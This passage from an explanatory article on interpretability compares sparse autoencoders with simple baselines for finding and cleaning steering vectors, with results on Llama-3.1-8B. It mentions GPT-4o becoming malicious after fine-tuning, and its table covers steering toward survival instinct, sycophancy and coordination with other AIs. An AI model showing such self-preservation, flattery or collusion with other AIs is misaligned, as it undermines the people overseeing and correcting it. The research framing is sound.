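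The experiment tested detection, so it provides little direct evidence about steering. The team also based its decision on a judgment about research effort: if SAEs had found the model's true concepts, they should by then have beaten simple baselines on some practical task. The team left open the possibility that SAEs are useful for exploring what a model is doing.

The team later modified this position but did not reverse it. In December 2025, it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing problems with measurable results and trying simple methods first. The same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. Both are consistent with treating SAEs as one tool among several.

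### What SAEs offer that the alternatives don't

Most of these comparisons start with a known concept, the setting that most favours the alternatives. A user who can name a concept can put it in a prompt or have a language model write labelled examples. Wu and colleagues put the cost of making 144 examples and training a vector on them at less than one cent per concept. SAEs therefore gain little from not needing labels when the user already knows what to look for.

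SAEs have a much greater advantage when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference between these two uses explains why some studies of SAEs are so much more encouraging than others. For example, the researchers who found the persona features in GPT-4o knew that fine-tuning had made the model malicious, but not that features for morally questionable characters and sarcasm would control the change. A difference-in-means vector could have captured the overall shift, but it would not have separated it into parts with recognisable meanings or suggested that the model was playing a character.

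Using an SAE to find steering directions doesn't require its features to be disentangled. It only has to supply some features that a person can recognise and that affect the behaviour, and the researcher can test each one before relying on it. Polysemantic features slow the search and make labels less reliable, and a concept may be split across several features, but the researcher can still find a useful direction. The search can miss a concept if the SAE has no feature for it. Once the researcher has found a concept, they can also collect examples of it and train a better vector to use instead of the feature.

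SAEs may also improve vectors that come from labelled data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such vectors include irrelevant differences between the two sets of examples. To remove these, they calculate how much each feature's average activation differs between the sets, keep the k features that differ most, and set the others to zero. They decode the result and add back the reconstruction error before computing the vector. Because the decoder is a sum, the cleaned difference-in-means vector is

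v′ = v − Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ

where v is the original vector, Δfᵢ is the difference in feature i's average activation, and the sum covers the features that were set to zero. The method therefore subtracts many small differences and keeps the large ones. Anything in the reconstruction error stays in the vector, whether or not it is relevant.

In Llama-3.1-8B, they tested four values of k, from 1,000 to 10,000 of the SAE's 131,072 features. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the intended behaviour:

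| Concept | Difference in means | Cleaned, best k | Cleaned, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 14% | 18% | 18% |

With the best k for each concept, cleaning helped on five of six concepts, by 4 to 10 percentage points. But each test had only 50 prompts, so these gains amount to two to five answers, and picking the best of four results makes any method look better. With the same k for every concept, the average success rate was between 19.0% and 23.3%, depending on k, compared with 19.7% for the original vectors. For linear probes, again with the same k for every concept, cleaning lowered the average from 17.3% to between 12.3% and 16.3%. Overall, the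 evidence that SAEs can improve labelled vectors is weak, though it is promising for one method.

Cleaning requires only limited disentanglement. The concept and the irrelevant differences must lie mostly in different features, because setting a feature to zero removes everything it carries. But the features don't have to be monosemantic or match concepts one-to-one. The concept can be spread over hundreds of features that are each hard to interpret, as long as they are the ones that differ most between the examples.

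SHIFT also requires that a person can recognise the features for the unwanted cue, that those features carry little of what the classifier should keep, and that the person finds nearly all of them. It therefore needs disentanglement for one pair of concepts and enough completeness to make the search practical. Changing one behaviour of a language model with one feature is the most demanding use, because the later layers must also respond selectively. Prompting and fine-tuning are also stronger alternatives here than in the other uses.
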